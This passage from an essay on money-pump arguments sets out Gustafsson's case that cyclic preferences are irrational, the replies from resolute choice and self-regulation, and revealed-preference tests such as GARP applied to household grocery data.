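Suppose she could refuse the first two offers without being irrational. She would then still be rational at the third offer and would take C. She would expect this at the second offer, so refusing it would mean choosing C over B. Since she prefers B, that would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose only that she could rationally refuse the first offer. She would still be rational at the second offer and, by the previous step, could not rationally refuse it, so she would take B. She would expect this at the first offer, so refusing it would mean choosing B over A−. Since she prefers A−, refusing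 the first offer would be irrational.

No such proof works for the pump with repeated offers. Accepting an offer in that pump leads to further choices, so the rational choice now depends on predictions that the weaker assumption does not support.

The design works for cycles of any length. If the agent's preferences are A₁ ≻ A₂ ≻ … ≻ Aₙ ≻ A₁ and she starts with A₁, the trader offers A₁−, then A₂, A₃ and so on up to Aₙ. She would accept the last offer because she prefers Aₙ to A₁, and the one before it because she prefers Aₙ₋₁ to Aₙ. The same reasoning continues back to the first offer, which she would accept because she prefers A₁− to A₂.

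The payment can also be large. Suppose that an extra cent never reverses her preference between neighbours in the cycle, however much she is already paying. The trader can then plan a much longer series of offers, ending with A for three cents, B for two cents and C for one cent, and continuing the same cycle backwards at higher prices. If he opens with contract A for $1,000,000.02, she accepts, by the same reasoning as before. The plan contains over 100 million offers, but she hears only the first because she accepts it.

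A short-sighted candidate would lose nothing in the Upfront Money Pump. She would see no reason to swap A for A− or for B, and at the third offer she would take C for free. The standard pump works only on short-sighted agents. Gustafsson needs to show that every otherwise rational agent with cyclic preferences is vulnerable to some pump, and the upfront version is meant for those who look ahead.

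### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson lists the assumptions behind the finished argument. In terms of the candidate, they are as follows.

- If she strictly prefers one option to another, she would still prefer it after some small payment.
- It is irrational knowingly to pay for something that one could have kept for free by turning down every offer.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. This is decision-tree separability.
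- She uses backward induction, at least at points she can reach without choosing irrationally.
- The series of offers is possible.
- If certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation.

The assumption about small payments rules out a candidate who avoids the pump by never paying for anything. A person might care only about whole coins and find even the smallest coin too much to pay, so Gustafsson replaces the payment with a chance of a payment. The candidate then faces a lottery between A and A−, with the chance of A− as small as necessary, and the trader still risks nothing. The payment doesn't have to be in money, and for some agents it can't be, because someone who doesn't mind having less money isn't irrational if she gives it away.

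Philosophers disagree more about whether paying shows irrationality. Several have objected that the candidate cannot secure A at the first offer, because she cannot make her later self turn down C. If so, A− is the best she can get. Gustafsson agrees that her first choice is rational given her preferences, but he says the preferences are at fault, since their cycle is the only reason she cannot get A.

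Rabinowicz built the first pump that works against an agent with foresight, but he did not think it proved cycles irrational. He argued that preferences can have good grounds, as the candidate's do, and that bad consequences don't automatically cancel those grounds. He compared the case to that of someone who fears she will be brainwashed. She thinks there is a 1/5 chance of this, and that it would lower her confidence in some claim to 1/2, when the right figure would be 3/4. A bookmaker can exploit her as follows.

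1. She pays $1 for a bet that returns $5 if the brainwashing happens. At a chance of 1/5 this is fair.
2. She pays $15 for a bet that returns $20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if the brainwashing does not happen. At a probability of 3/4 this is also fair.
3. If the brainwashing happens, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for $10, which she then considers fair because her confidence has fallen to 1/2.

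If she isn't brainwashed, she loses $1 on the first bet, and if she is, she gains $4 on that bet and loses $5 on the second. She loses a dollar either way, even though she was reasonable to distrust her future opinion. Backward induction doesn't prevent the loss if the bookmaker adds a small reward to each bet and will make his last offer whatever she does now.

Rabinowicz himself points out that the brainwashed woman expects her judgement to get worse, whereas the candidate expects her preferences to stay the same. He therefore adds a comparison with a married couple who share their money. If the wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B, a trader can take them from A to B to C and back to A, charging at every step, even though neither of them has cyclic preferences. He thinks that one person at different times may be in a similar position, and that acting as a unit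 over time is desirable but not rationally required.

Gustafsson answers this kind of comparison in a reply to the philosopher Brian Hedden. People with different preferences, he argues, can easily end up with a result that they all like less than another they could have had. But the candidate has the same preferences at every offer and knows what she has already done, so one would expect her to be able to cooperate with herself. This is a fair reply to the comparison with the couple, but it doesn't resolve the more basic disagreement about whether a preference can be justified by reasons that have nothing to do with where it leads.

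The assumption that the offers are possible can fail for unusual outcomes. Suppose that population A consists of many people with excellent lives. A+ adds a great many people whose lives are barely good. Z has the same people as A+, but everyone's life is only just worth living. Total well-being is higher in Z than in A+ because the many added people live slightly better. It is common to prefer A to Z, Z to A+, and A+ to A. Pumping someone with these preferences would require being able to bring the same additional people into existence by several different routes. On one view about identity, nobody could have come into existence through any causal history except the actual one, so the pump is impossible. Gustafsson rejects this view because he thinks that beginnings should be treated like ends, and it would be implausible to claim that each person could die in only one way.

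### Traders that nobody meets

The most common practical response is that no such dean exists. The philosopher David Lewis made the same point about the betting version of the argument, in a line Levy quotes, "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". Lewis did not regard this as an objection, because he thought that an agent whom a bookmaker could exploit has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational even if she never loses money.

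Gustafsson argues similarly, and he needs the last assumption on his list to do so. He argues that a person's rationality should not depend on whom she happens to meet, just as many people think her moral goodness should not depend on luck. If her preferences would force her to choose irrationally in some possible situation, they are already defective.

This means the argument doesn't depend on how common money pumps are, but it also limits what the argument can establish. Gustafsson says he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, or that it is useful to avoid them. Someone with cyclic preferences could accept every step of the argument and still have no practical reason to change them, unless a cycle can also leave her worse off when there is no trader.

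Experimenters have found that people do not let others pump them for money indefinitely. Gustafsson doesn't count this against the money-pump argument. He thinks that if people revise their preferences when they notice what is happening, they have learned the argument's lesson.

### Resolute choice and agents with memory

The candidate would escape the Upfront Money Pump if she could plan at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute agent follows the plan she has adopted even where she would have chosen differently without it. At the third offer, the candidate would keep A although she prefers C. This conflicts with decision-tree separability, because her choice depends on a plan she made in a part of the decision tree that she can no longer reach.

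Gustafsson argues that if the agent still prefers C, all things considered, at the third offer, then refusing it goes against her own preference and seems irrational. A defender of resolute choice might reply that the plan has served her well, since without it she would have ended up with A−. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to make the plan, but that A− is no longer the alternative. If the agent drops the plan now, she gets C, which she prefers.

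McClennen himself thought that adopting the plan changes the candidate's preferences, so that by the third offer she prefers A to C and the dean gets nothing. But she has then escaped by giving up her cycle, so Gustafsson counts this as a success for the argument. He also claims that changing one's preferences is an option the original problem didn't include, and that if we add it, we can attach a drawback large enough to make the candidate reject it. Rabinowicz denies that the option is additional. A resolute agent can still depart from her plan at every later offer, so following it takes a series of decisions that were already in the problem.

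In the problem as described, she can still accept C. A plan might make her unable to, as the ropes prevented Odysseus from steering towards the Sirens, but people can generally break their plans.

A subtler suggestion is that she cares about keeping to her plans, or about not being a money pump. Then "A, as planned" is a different outcome from plain A, and she can prefer it to "C, after breaking my plan". Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about such things for their own sake. She has no reason to follow a plan just because she once made it, if her reasons for making it have gone. The fact that she could once have had A for free is a sunk cost. He admits that this is a substantive restriction on what a rational person may care about, and that a purely formal decision theory would not include it. So his reply will not persuade anyone who thinks that rationality leaves people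 free to care about anything. The dispute depends on how finely we may describe outcomes, which also determines whether a utility function gives any information about an agent.

The same issue arises for agents with memory. Under separability, the candidate can remember the earlier offers, but her memories give her no reason to choose differently unless they bear on what can still happen. In the standard pump, she might follow a rule never to accept a worse version of something she used to have. She would then refuse A− at the third offer because she once held A. The rule protects her, but it makes her keep B when she prefers A−.

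Some writers reject separability altogether. The online essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects it for updateless agents, which follow the policy that would have been best from the outset, even after they learn where in the decision tree they are. Suppose a stranger tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, he gives her $100, but only if he has reliably predicted that she would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying can no longer gain her anything. But a policy of paying gains $45 on average, while a policy of refusing gains nothing.

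Cases like this are a reason to doubt separability as a general principle, but a weaker reason to doubt it in the Upfront Money Pump, which involves no coin. The candidate who refuses C at the third offer doesn't gain anything in another branch by refusing. She gains only in the sense that a policy of refusing gets her A without the payment she would make if she followed her preferences.

Choosing the best policy is also hard for her, because for each of A, A−, B and C there is another she prefers. The Uncovered-Choice Rule would let her aim for A, B or C, but a defender of cycles has to explain why that is the right rule. Rabinowicz similarly argues that resolute agents can choose a result and plan for it only if the cycle is benign, because in a vicious cycle no result is worth choosing. He concludes that resoluteness is a useful ability that varies from person to person and can be trained,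 but that lacking it is not irrational.

### Self-regulation

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed in 2017 that an agent with cyclic preferences could protect herself without binding her future choices, an approach Gustafsson calls self-regulation. The agent avoids, if she can, any option that might rationally lead to a result she would not have picked from all the available results at the start. The Uncovered-Choice Rule does not permit picking A− from A, A−, B and C, so the candidate turns down the first offer. She then takes B, which the rule allows, and pays nothing.

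Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof about the Upfront Money Pump still applies to the candidate. It shows that refusing the first offer is irrational, so she avoids the payment only by being irrational in another way. Ahmed answered that she still isn't exploited, but Gustafsson considers that irrelevant, because the question was whether her preferences are rational. Ahmed also suggested that, with her later choices held fixed, she should take an option only if she would choose its result from everything available at the start. Gustafsson objects that this is practically the same as self-regulation and so assumes what Ahmed needs to show. Gustafsson thinks the candidate should compare A− with B, because she would get B by refusing, while Ahmed thinks she should compare it with everything she could obtain by some series of choices.

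One could try to trap such agents without relying on backward induction. *A Deluxe Money Pump* answers the appeal to foresight with dominance reasoning, which favours an option that is better however the open questions turn out. John Cantwell's design lets the candidate pick one of three menus: A− or B, B− or C, and C− or A. She would take the soured contract from each, so whichever menu she picks, she pays for something she could have had for free from another. But if she starts with A, she might finish with C−, which she prefers to A, and the dean would have given her C in return for her money. The dean therefore can't count on a profit, and it is less clear that she has been foolish.

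Gustafsson therefore built a pump that uses chance to exploit self-regulating agents. The candidate starts with a lottery ticket that will give her A, B or C, each with probability 1/3. The dean offers to leave her alone if she pays him $20. If she refuses, he waits for the draw and then offers, for $40, to exchange A for C, B for A, or C for B. We assume that $40 is too little to reverse any of her preferences.

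| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses everything | A | B | C |
| She pays at once | A less $20 | B less $20 | C less $20 |
| She refuses, then swaps | C less $40 | A less $40 | B less $40 |

She can foresee that she would accept the swap after any draw, so if she refuses to pay at once, she faces an equal chance of each contract less $40. If she pays, she faces the same chances less only $20, which is better. Self-regulation doesn't forbid paying, because she wouldn't have chosen either of the two results she can expect over the free ticket. So she pays $20 and keeps the ticket she already had.

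This pump needs the further assumption that she compares lotteries by their overall chances. The ticket followed by a swap gives the same chances as the free ticket, except that everything costs $40 more, so on this comparison she prefers the free ticket. If she looks at each draw separately, she prefers the ticket followed by a swap, because she prefers the swap after every draw. Gustafsson notes that an agent with a cycle of this kind cannot accept both ways of comparing lotteries. Someone with a utility function never faces this conflict. The swap cannot have a higher utility after every draw, because that would make the total of the three utilities higher, while lowering the value of every contract makes the total lower. A defender of cycles could resist the pump by giving up the comparison of overall chances, but would then have to say that an equal chance of A, B and C is no better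 than the same chance of each at a cost of $40.

### An endless series of offers

Some critics think that money pumps prove too much, because an infinite series of offers can exploit people whose preferences are faultless. Suppose the candidate's preferences have no cycle and she simply prefers more money. The dean offers her an endless series of raises, one at a time. She can refuse the next raise at any point and keep what she has gained, so stopping after one more raise is always better than stopping now. But if she accepts every raise, she must return them all and pay a small sum as well, which leaves her with A−.

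Gustafsson replies that an agent who looks ahead won't accept every offer. Suppose rationality required her to accept them all. At the first offer, she would foresee that accepting leads to A−, while refusing leaves her with A. She should therefore refuse, which contradicts the supposition. To show that accepting every offer isn't even permitted, he adds a more cautious principle, which forbids an option if she could choose rationally afterwards and still end up with something worse than anything she could rationally end up with after the alternative.

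From that she knows what not to do, but not when to stop. She could not adopt a rule of ending every such series at the first opportunity, because the dean could begin by offering to leave for a slightly smaller fee than she would owe after accepting all the raises. Under that rule she would pay the fee, although she could have kept A.

Gustafsson only sketches an answer. He suggests that she should keep A and take no raises, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. If she planned to stop after a million raises, she would prefer another million once she got there. She could instead refuse each offer with some tiny probability, which would guarantee that she stopped eventually, but when the time came to refuse, she might be tempted to randomize again. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, by contrast, argued in 2004 that someone who cannot bind herself or influence her later choices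 is required to accept every offer, and so ends up with A−.

In Gustafsson's answer, the candidate gives up raises she could have had for nothing, and she would give up some wherever she stopped. He concludes that missing a sure gain is not a sign of irrationality, whereas paying for what one already has is. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz recall that, before the Upfront Money Pump, Rabinowicz had described a similar series of offers in which an agent with cyclic preferences ends up with A when she could have had A and a bonus. If missing the bonus were enough to show that this agent is irrational, the candidate would be irrational too, even though she did nothing wrong.

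Missing a $20 raise and losing $20 both leave the candidate $20 short of what she could have had, so the distinction between them may not matter so much. But the two cases are still not equally troubling for their agents, because the trader needs infinitely many offers to create a problem for someone who just wants more money and only three for someone with a cycle.

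## What a cycle wastes, and how much

Suppose a hotel guest prefers room B to room A, room C to room B, and room A to room C. Changing rooms is free, and she moves whenever the hotel offers her a room she prefers. After three moves she is back in A. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *a confusion about preference orderings* that nothing has gone wrong. If the room is all she cares about, being in A after three moves is as good for her as being in A after none, and she could repeat the cycle ten thousand times without ending up worse off. Anyone who feels she must have lost something is probably thinking of her time or effort, and so assuming that she cares about more than the room.

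### From a circle to a spiral

Now suppose she starts with $10 and tips the porter $1 for each move. She goes from A with $10 to B with $9, then to C with $8, then to A with $7. If she cares about money, a full description of her situation has to include it, and A with $7 is a different and worse situation than A with $10. Each further cycle through the three rooms brings her back to A with another $3 gone.

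The porter doesn't need to know anything about her preferences, and she would lose just as much if she spent the dollar on petrol instead. So a cycle can leave someone worse off even if nobody is exploiting her, as long as moving between the options uses up something she values.

Whether the cycle loses her money depends on the world as well as on her preferences. As nostalgebraist points out, if she could turn $7 into $10 whenever she liked, she could get back to where she started, and the cycle would be harmless, with one extra step. So she loses money only if each move costs something, the money doesn't come back by itself, and the moves remain available. She must also still prefer the next room when she has a dollar less.

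He then argues that the guest loses money only because she doesn't plan. Someone who only takes steps she likes can do badly even without cyclic preferences. Suppose another guest likes C best, then A, then B, and can get from A to C only through B. If she never moves to a room she likes less, she will stay in A. On this view, short-sightedness causes the trouble in both cases, not the cycle. He is right about the guest on the staircase, who could just stop. But the Upfront Money Pump makes an agent with cyclic preferences pay even if she looks ahead, so short-sightedness can't be the whole explanation.

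In a footnote he suggests that a better reason to avoid cycles might be that they give a planner nothing definite to aim for. The guest can see that she shouldn't go all the way down to A with $7. But she prefers B with $9 to A with $10, C with $8 to B with $9, and A with $10 to C with $8, so her preferences don't determine where she should stop. This reason would apply even if moving cost nothing, but it doesn't measure how much a cycle wastes.

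### Resources as a measuring stick

Money can also show how much an agent loses, because more of it is better, other things being equal, and amounts of it add up. For the same reasons, it can measure how far apart two options are for a particular agent. If a guest pays $3 to move from A to B, then B is worth at least $3 more to her than A. If she also pays $2 to move from B to C, then C is worth at least $5 more to her than A.

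Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave meaning to the distances between utilities by asking which gambles an agent would accept. Payments give these distances meaning without gambles. The resource could be energy or working hours instead of money, provided that the agent wants more of it and that amounts of it can be added together.

The measurement goes wrong if using up the resource is part of what the agent wants. Someone who walks round a park ends where she began, with less energy, but she has wasted nothing if she went out for the exercise. The measurement also goes wrong if the agent makes a move only to reach a later option. A guest who pays $3 to move from A to B because she can then get to C hasn't shown that B itself is worth $3 more to her than A. To infer values from payments, we have to assume that she considers each move for its own sake.

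### A utility function or a money pump

Suppose we have a finite list of moves that an agent has made, along with what she paid for each. A payment can be negative, which means that she received money for moving. We want to give every option x a number u(x), measured in dollars, that fits the whole list. If she paid p to move from x to y, then y must be worth at least p more to her than x, so we require

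u(y) − u(x) ≥ p.

Suppose a guest pays $3 to move from A to B, pays $2 to move from B to C, and accepts $4 to move from C back to A. The values assigned to A, B and C would have to satisfy three conditions.

- u(B) − u(A) ≥ 3
- u(C) − u(B) ≥ 2
- u(A) − u(C) ≥ −4

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≥ 1, because each number on the left is added once and subtracted once, so no numbers can satisfy them all. The guest has paid $5, received $4 and returned to her original room, so she loses $1 each time she completes the cycle.

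If she insists on $5 for the last move, the payments round the loop add up to zero, and u(A) = 0, u(B) = 3 and u(C) = 5 satisfy all three conditions. If she insists on $6, she gains $1 a lap, and the conditions allow C to be worth anywhere from $5 to $6 more than A.

Likewise, for any finite list of moves, numbers that satisfy all the conditions exist exactly when no closed loop has payments that add up to more than zero. The addition above proves one direction, since it works for a loop of any length. For the other, suppose that no loop has a positive total. Let u(y) be the largest total that the agent could pay along any chain of listed moves ending in y, counting zero for the chain with no moves. This largest total exists because going round a loop never increases the total, so we need to consider only the finitely many chains that visit no option twice. If she paid p to move from x to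 y, adding this move to the most expensive chain ending in x gives a chain ending in y with a total of u(x) + p. So u(y) is at least u(x) + p, as required.

For any list of priced moves, there is therefore either a utility function of this kind or a money pump, but never both. Having such a utility function is a stricter condition than having no cycle among the rooms. The guest who accepts $4 pays to go from A to B and from B to C but has to be paid to return from C to A, so her choices among the rooms alone contain no cycle, and she could rank them C ≻ B ≻ A. Her cycle appears only when we include her money. If she starts in A with $10, she moves to B with $7, to C with $5 and back to A with $9, which she likes less than A with $10. The guest with the cycle of rooms is the special case in which she pays for every move round the loop, so her choices could not fit a utility function of this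 kind however small the payments were.

The loss also measures how far her choices are from fitting a utility function. Suppose we let each condition fail by some amount and minimize the total. For the guest who accepts $4, the smallest possible total is $1, which is also what she loses on each lap. For example, u(A) = 0, u(B) = 3 and u(C) = 5 satisfy the first two conditions and miss the third by $1.

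All this assumes that the price a guest accepts for a move doesn't depend on how much money she has, so earlier payments don't alter what she is willing to pay later. Suppose she gave up C for A in return for $4 when she was almost broke, and paid $5 to go from A to C years later when she was rich. She is back in C with $1 less than if she had stayed there, and no dollar values for A and C fit both moves. But she may have done well out of it, because the $4 came when she badly needed it, and in effect she took out a loan and paid interest. The $1 counts as waste only if a dollar is worth the same to her on both occasions.

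### Preferences in a shopping basket

Few people trade hotel rooms in circles, but almost everyone buys groceries at changing prices, and each purchase gives the same kind of information. A shopper who buys one basket when another would have cost $2 less has in effect paid $2 to have the first instead of the second.

Suppose in March a tin of beans costs $1 and a tin of soup costs $2, and a shopper buys 2 tins of beans and 4 of soup. In April the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 tins of beans and 2 of soup.

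| | March basket (2 beans, 4 soup) | April basket (4 beans, 2 soup) |
|---|---|---|
| At March prices | **$10** | $8 |
| At April prices | $8 | **$10** |

The amounts in bold are what she spent. In March she paid $2 more than the April basket would have cost, and in April $2 more than the March basket would have cost. So each basket would have to be worth at least $2 more to her than the other. If she had bought the baskets in the opposite order, she would have had the same twelve tins for $16 instead of $20. A trader who bought them in that order, and sold her each basket at the current price when she wanted it, would make the $4 difference.

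Economists say a shopper reveals a preference for the basket she buys over any other she could have afforded with the same money. The preference is strict if the other basket would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any loop of revealed preferences in which at least one is strict. It has the same form as Bossert and Suzumura's consistency. The shopper with the tins violates GARP because she revealed a strict preference for each basket over the other.

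Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sidney Afriat published in 1967, connects this axiom to utility. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) states it for any finite record of prices and purchases. The record satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function ranks each purchase at least as high as every basket the shopper could have afforded, and strictly above every basket that would have cost less. Without the second condition, a function that gave every basket the same number would fit any record.

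If any utility function fits a finite record of a shopper's purchases, so does one that is continuous, rises with the quantity of each good and gives diminishing returns. So the record can never show that the shopper is maximising a utility function that lacks these properties.

GARP is weaker than the condition on priced moves. Lanier and colleagues show the difference with a shopper who buys one unit of each of two goods when each costs $1 a unit, and two units of each when each costs $2. In the first month she declined the larger basket at an extra cost of $2, so it was worth at most $2 more to her than the smaller one. In the second month she paid $4 extra for it, so it was worth at least $4 more. If her dollar values were fixed, these choices would be inconsistent and a trader could make $2 from her. But her values may have changed, for example if the second month was December and the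 goods were festive. Her choices also satisfy GARP, because the larger basket cost more than she spent in the first month, so buying the smaller one did not reveal a preference for it. A utility function that adds up the units fits her purchases, since each month she bought as many units as her spending allowed.

To collect his $2, the trader would have to lose $2 in the first month and make $4 in the second. Against the shopper with the tins, he makes money in both months. Lanier and colleagues prove that, in general, if no pump of any kind is possible, there is a utility function measured in money, as with the hotel rooms. They also prove that if the only possible pumps require the trader to lose money on at least one round, a utility function still exists, but differences in utility need not match any payments.

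They also show that, for both kinds of pump, the most a trader could make equals the total amount by which the shopper falls short of maximising a utility function measured in money, using the function that makes this total smallest. For pumps in which the trader may never lose on a round, they measure the shortfall by comparing each purchase only with baskets that would have cost no more. The shopper with the tins falls short by at least $4 in total, whichever function we choose.

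### What 494 households wasted

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) used this idea to measure how badly real households violate GARP. Their money pump index is the amount a trader could make from a loop, divided by what the household spent during the periods in the loop. The shopper with the tins scores 4/20, or 20%.

The data came from checkout scanners at four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest, and covered 494 households from June 1991 to June 1993. The study looked at fourteen categories of goods, including coffee, eggs and pizza, and combined the purchases of each brand over four weeks to reduce the effect of stockpiling. This gave 26 periods for each household, and so 325 pairs of periods to compare.

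They found that 396 of the 494 households violated GARP at least once. For 395 of them a loop of just two periods was enough, as with the tins, and searching for loops of three and four periods added only one more household. But the typical violation was small, with the index averaging about 6% among households that had any, or $12.80 on an average monthly food bill of $213. Violations were also rare, as these households had on average only about three among their 325 pairs of periods. So the 6% is the waste within the periods that form a loop, not a share of everything a household spent on food in two years.

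Poorer households and smaller households had more severe violations. Echenique and colleagues also report more severe violations among older and less educated households, though these differences are not statistically significant at the usual level in their regressions.

They stopped at loops of four periods because 26 periods allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible loops. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013), in a comment on the study, showed that averaging the index over all of a household's violations is impractical on large datasets, and proposed using the largest or smallest violation, which a computer can find quickly. Lanier and colleagues object to both the average and the maximum. In one of their examples, a small change to one purchase removes the two smallest of a shopper's four violations, which raises her average loss from $1.50 to $2. In another, the largest single pump yields $5,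 but a trader could make $8 by running two separate pumps worth $4 each. Their own measure is the most a trader could make in total, which is also quick to calculate.

A violation may not reflect anything about a household's preferences if the prices are slightly wrong. Echenique and colleagues used the prices on the shelf, but some shoppers had coupons, and the scanners recorded a coupon only when someone used it. They found that price errors about as large as the typical coupon discount could explain all of the violations. Even with errors a fifth as large, the researchers could rule out this explanation for only about 5% of the violations.

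This is weaker support for rationality than it seems because, as its designers acknowledge, the test counts doubtful cases as rational. The test also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household in every period, which might not be true of the festive shopper.

Random shopping can also pass this test. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their actual budgets among the brands at random, three or four out of 494 violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real households. This is because, with hundreds of brands, a random division tends to be fairly even, and someone who always divided her budget exactly evenly would satisfy GARP. Satisfying GARP is therefore poor evidence that a household is maximising anything.

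In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) reversed the burden of proof by assuming that a household shops at random unless its purchases show otherwise. For each of the same 494 households, they kept the budget and prices in each period but shuffled the proportions in which the household bought goods, so that its March mix might be paired with July's budget and prices. If the household pays attention to prices, its real purchases should fit a utility function better than most of the shuffled ones.

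Cherchye and colleagues checked for loops of every length and found that 416 households violated GARP. They measured how close each household came to satisfying it with Afriat's efficiency index. The index counts only a share of each budget when working out what else the household could have afforded, and the score is the largest share at which the violations disappear. The shopper with the tins scores 0.8, because the other basket would have cost $8 of her $10. The median household scored 0.97, close to the maximum of 1, yet they could reject random shopping for only 10% of the households at the 1% significance level and 40% at the 10% level. The household figures come from their working paper, later published in a journal as *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?* (2025).

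When they tested the stricter hypothesis of a utility function measured in money, the fit was worse, with a median of 0.84, but they could now reject random shopping for 24% of the households at the 1% level. Random shopping often meets the weaker condition, so a household that almost meets it is harder to distinguish from a random shopper than one that roughly meets the stricter condition. The small losses in the scanner data are therefore compatible with households that nearly maximise utility, but for most households the data are also compatible with ignoring prices.

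### Tastes that change

Purchases in different months count as a cycle only if the shopper's preferences stayed the same. If she liked soup better in March and beans better in April, she wasted nothing, and swapping the baskets to save $4 would have given her the food she liked less in each month.

Echenique and colleagues looked for signs of changing tastes in purchases of ice cream, which people buy more of in summer. If seasonal tastes caused the violations, losses should be larger when the two periods come from seasons with different demand. Instead, the index averaged less for summer and winter (1.52%) than for winter and spring (2.16%). But stores may lower prices when demand is high, which would hide a change in taste, and a test based on seasons can't detect changes unrelated to the time of year.

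Dunbar (2024), in *Preferences, Monetary Policy and Household Inflation*, instead treats the money pump cost as a measure of how much it costs households to change their preferences. He calculated it between consecutive months for about 11,000 households in two American counties from 2001 to 2011. In an average month, 30 to 40% of them had a positive cost.

That share isn't comparable with the 396 out of 494, because Dunbar counts every household from which a trader could have made money over the two months, even if the trader would have had to lose money in one of them. A household can have a positive cost without violating the weak axiom of revealed preference, the version of GARP for loops of two, although Dunbar describes a positive cost as a violation. For example, the shopper who buys more in December despite the higher prices has a positive cost but satisfies both axioms. Some of Dunbar's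 households may therefore just have needed more food in one month, without having a cycle or a change of preferences.

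## What avoiding cycles leaves open: intransitivity and incompleteness

Suppose the coffee drinker prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between A and C. Her preferences contain no cycle, so she has a one-way utility function, such as 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The largest difference in utility is between A and C, although she considers them equally good.

Even this utility function exists only because the list of cups is so short. Let A− be cup A for ten cents more, and suppose she still prefers it to B. Since she is indifferent between A and C, even a slightly higher price for A makes her prefer C, so she prefers C to A−. Her preferences now contain the strict cycle A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A−, and no utility function can represent them.

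### When two of the three options are equally good

The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on her original three cups. The trader's last offer would be C in exchange for A, which she might accept or refuse. If she refused B at the second offer, she could therefore end up with A, which is better than B, or C, which is worse. But the pump does work on the cycle of A−, B and C. *Money-Pump Arguments* traces this approach, which uses sourings to turn indifferences into strict preferences, to McClennen.

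The weak step is inferring "C is better than A−" from "C is as good as A, and A is better than A−". This inference is an instance of transitivity, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts transitivity. Such a person might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1. Gustafsson answers that indifference that persists after a price rise behaves just like a preferential gap, and he has a separate money pump for gaps. He also gives two arguments that avoid the disputed step.

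One of them adds an offer to the Upfront Money Pump. Let C+ be cup C with a discount so small that she still prefers B to C+. She doesn't prefer A to C+, assuming that improving one of two equally good options doesn't make it worse than the other. If her preferences have no gaps, she therefore ranks C+ at least as high as A. She starts with A, and the trader makes four offers.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
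|---|---|---|---|
| First | A− | B | Accept |
| Second | B | C+ | Accept |
| Third | C+ | A or C | Accept |
| Fourth | C | A | Either |

At the fourth offer she could take either cup, so if she refuses C+ at the third, she will end up with A, which is no better than C+, or with C, which is worse. She therefore accepts C+, since refusing could leave her worse off but not better off. The second offer is then a choice between B and C+, and she takes B. The first is a choice between A− and B, and she takes A−, paying for the cup she already had.

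This pump doesn't work on the drinker who cares only about taste. She prefers C to A and is indifferent between B and each of them. The trader would need a discount on B that left her preferring A, but any discount would make her prefer B.

Gustafsson's other argument also applies to her. A trader offers three tickets, each of which awards a cup depending on whether a spinner stops on red, green or blue.

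| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | A | B | C |
| Ticket 2 | B | C | A |
| Ticket 3 | C | A | B |

The drinker with A ≻ B ≻ C who is indifferent between A and C gets a better cup from ticket 1 than from ticket 2 on red and green, and an equally good one on blue. The argument assumes she should prefer a ticket that is at least as good on every colour and better on some colour that might come up. So she prefers ticket 1 to ticket 2, and for the same reason ticket 2 to ticket 3 and ticket 3 to ticket 1. These strict preferences form a cycle, and the Upfront Money Pump works on it. The taste-only drinker has the same cycle, because for her each ticket is better than the next on one colour and equally good on the other two.

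Either drinker can escape by comparing the tickets differently. If the three colours are equally likely, every ticket gives a 1/3 chance of each cup, so a drinker who compares only the overall chances will see no difference between the tickets. But she must then deny that a ticket which is never worse and sometimes better is the better one. Gustafsson admits that his principle may seem to assume part of the independence condition. It doesn't assume transitivity, though, which makes it a fairer premise here than the one about sourings.

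The arguments from sourings and from tickets both extend, without assuming completeness, to longer loops that contain at least one strict preference. If they succeed, an agent without gaps in her preferences needs transitive preferences to be safe from money pumps. With transitive preferences, she also has a two-way representation on any finite set of options.

### Trading across a gap

Elliott Thornley, writing online as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), illustrates a gap with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose the owner of the egg can't say which she would rather have, and a dollar more or less doesn't settle it. A trader who has found the album offers it to her for the egg. If she accepts, he offers her the egg back for the album and a dollar.

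A is the egg, B is the album, and A− is the egg less a dollar. She prefers A to A−, but she has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but if she accepts both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump and cites Ruth Chang's 1997 work for it.

Her preferences permit this loss but don't require it, since she could also refuse the first offer and keep the egg, or accept it and then keep the album, without acting against any preference. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and considers it a poor way to exploit anyone, because the trader may end up only swapping an album for an egg. An agent with cyclic preferences, however, has no rational alternative to paying in the Upfront Money Pump.

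### How caution can cost a dollar

To show that gaps are irrational, Gustafsson first asks where the owner goes wrong if she makes both trades. His answer has five steps.

- Making both trades is irrational, because she ends up with A− when she could have kept A.
- If a series of choices is irrational although the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational.
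- Buying the egg back is not irrational. By then she can't have it for free, and she doesn't prefer the album to the egg less a dollar. This step relies on decision-tree separability.
- So her mistake was to give up the egg.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact does later. So giving up the egg is irrational even if she then keeps the album.

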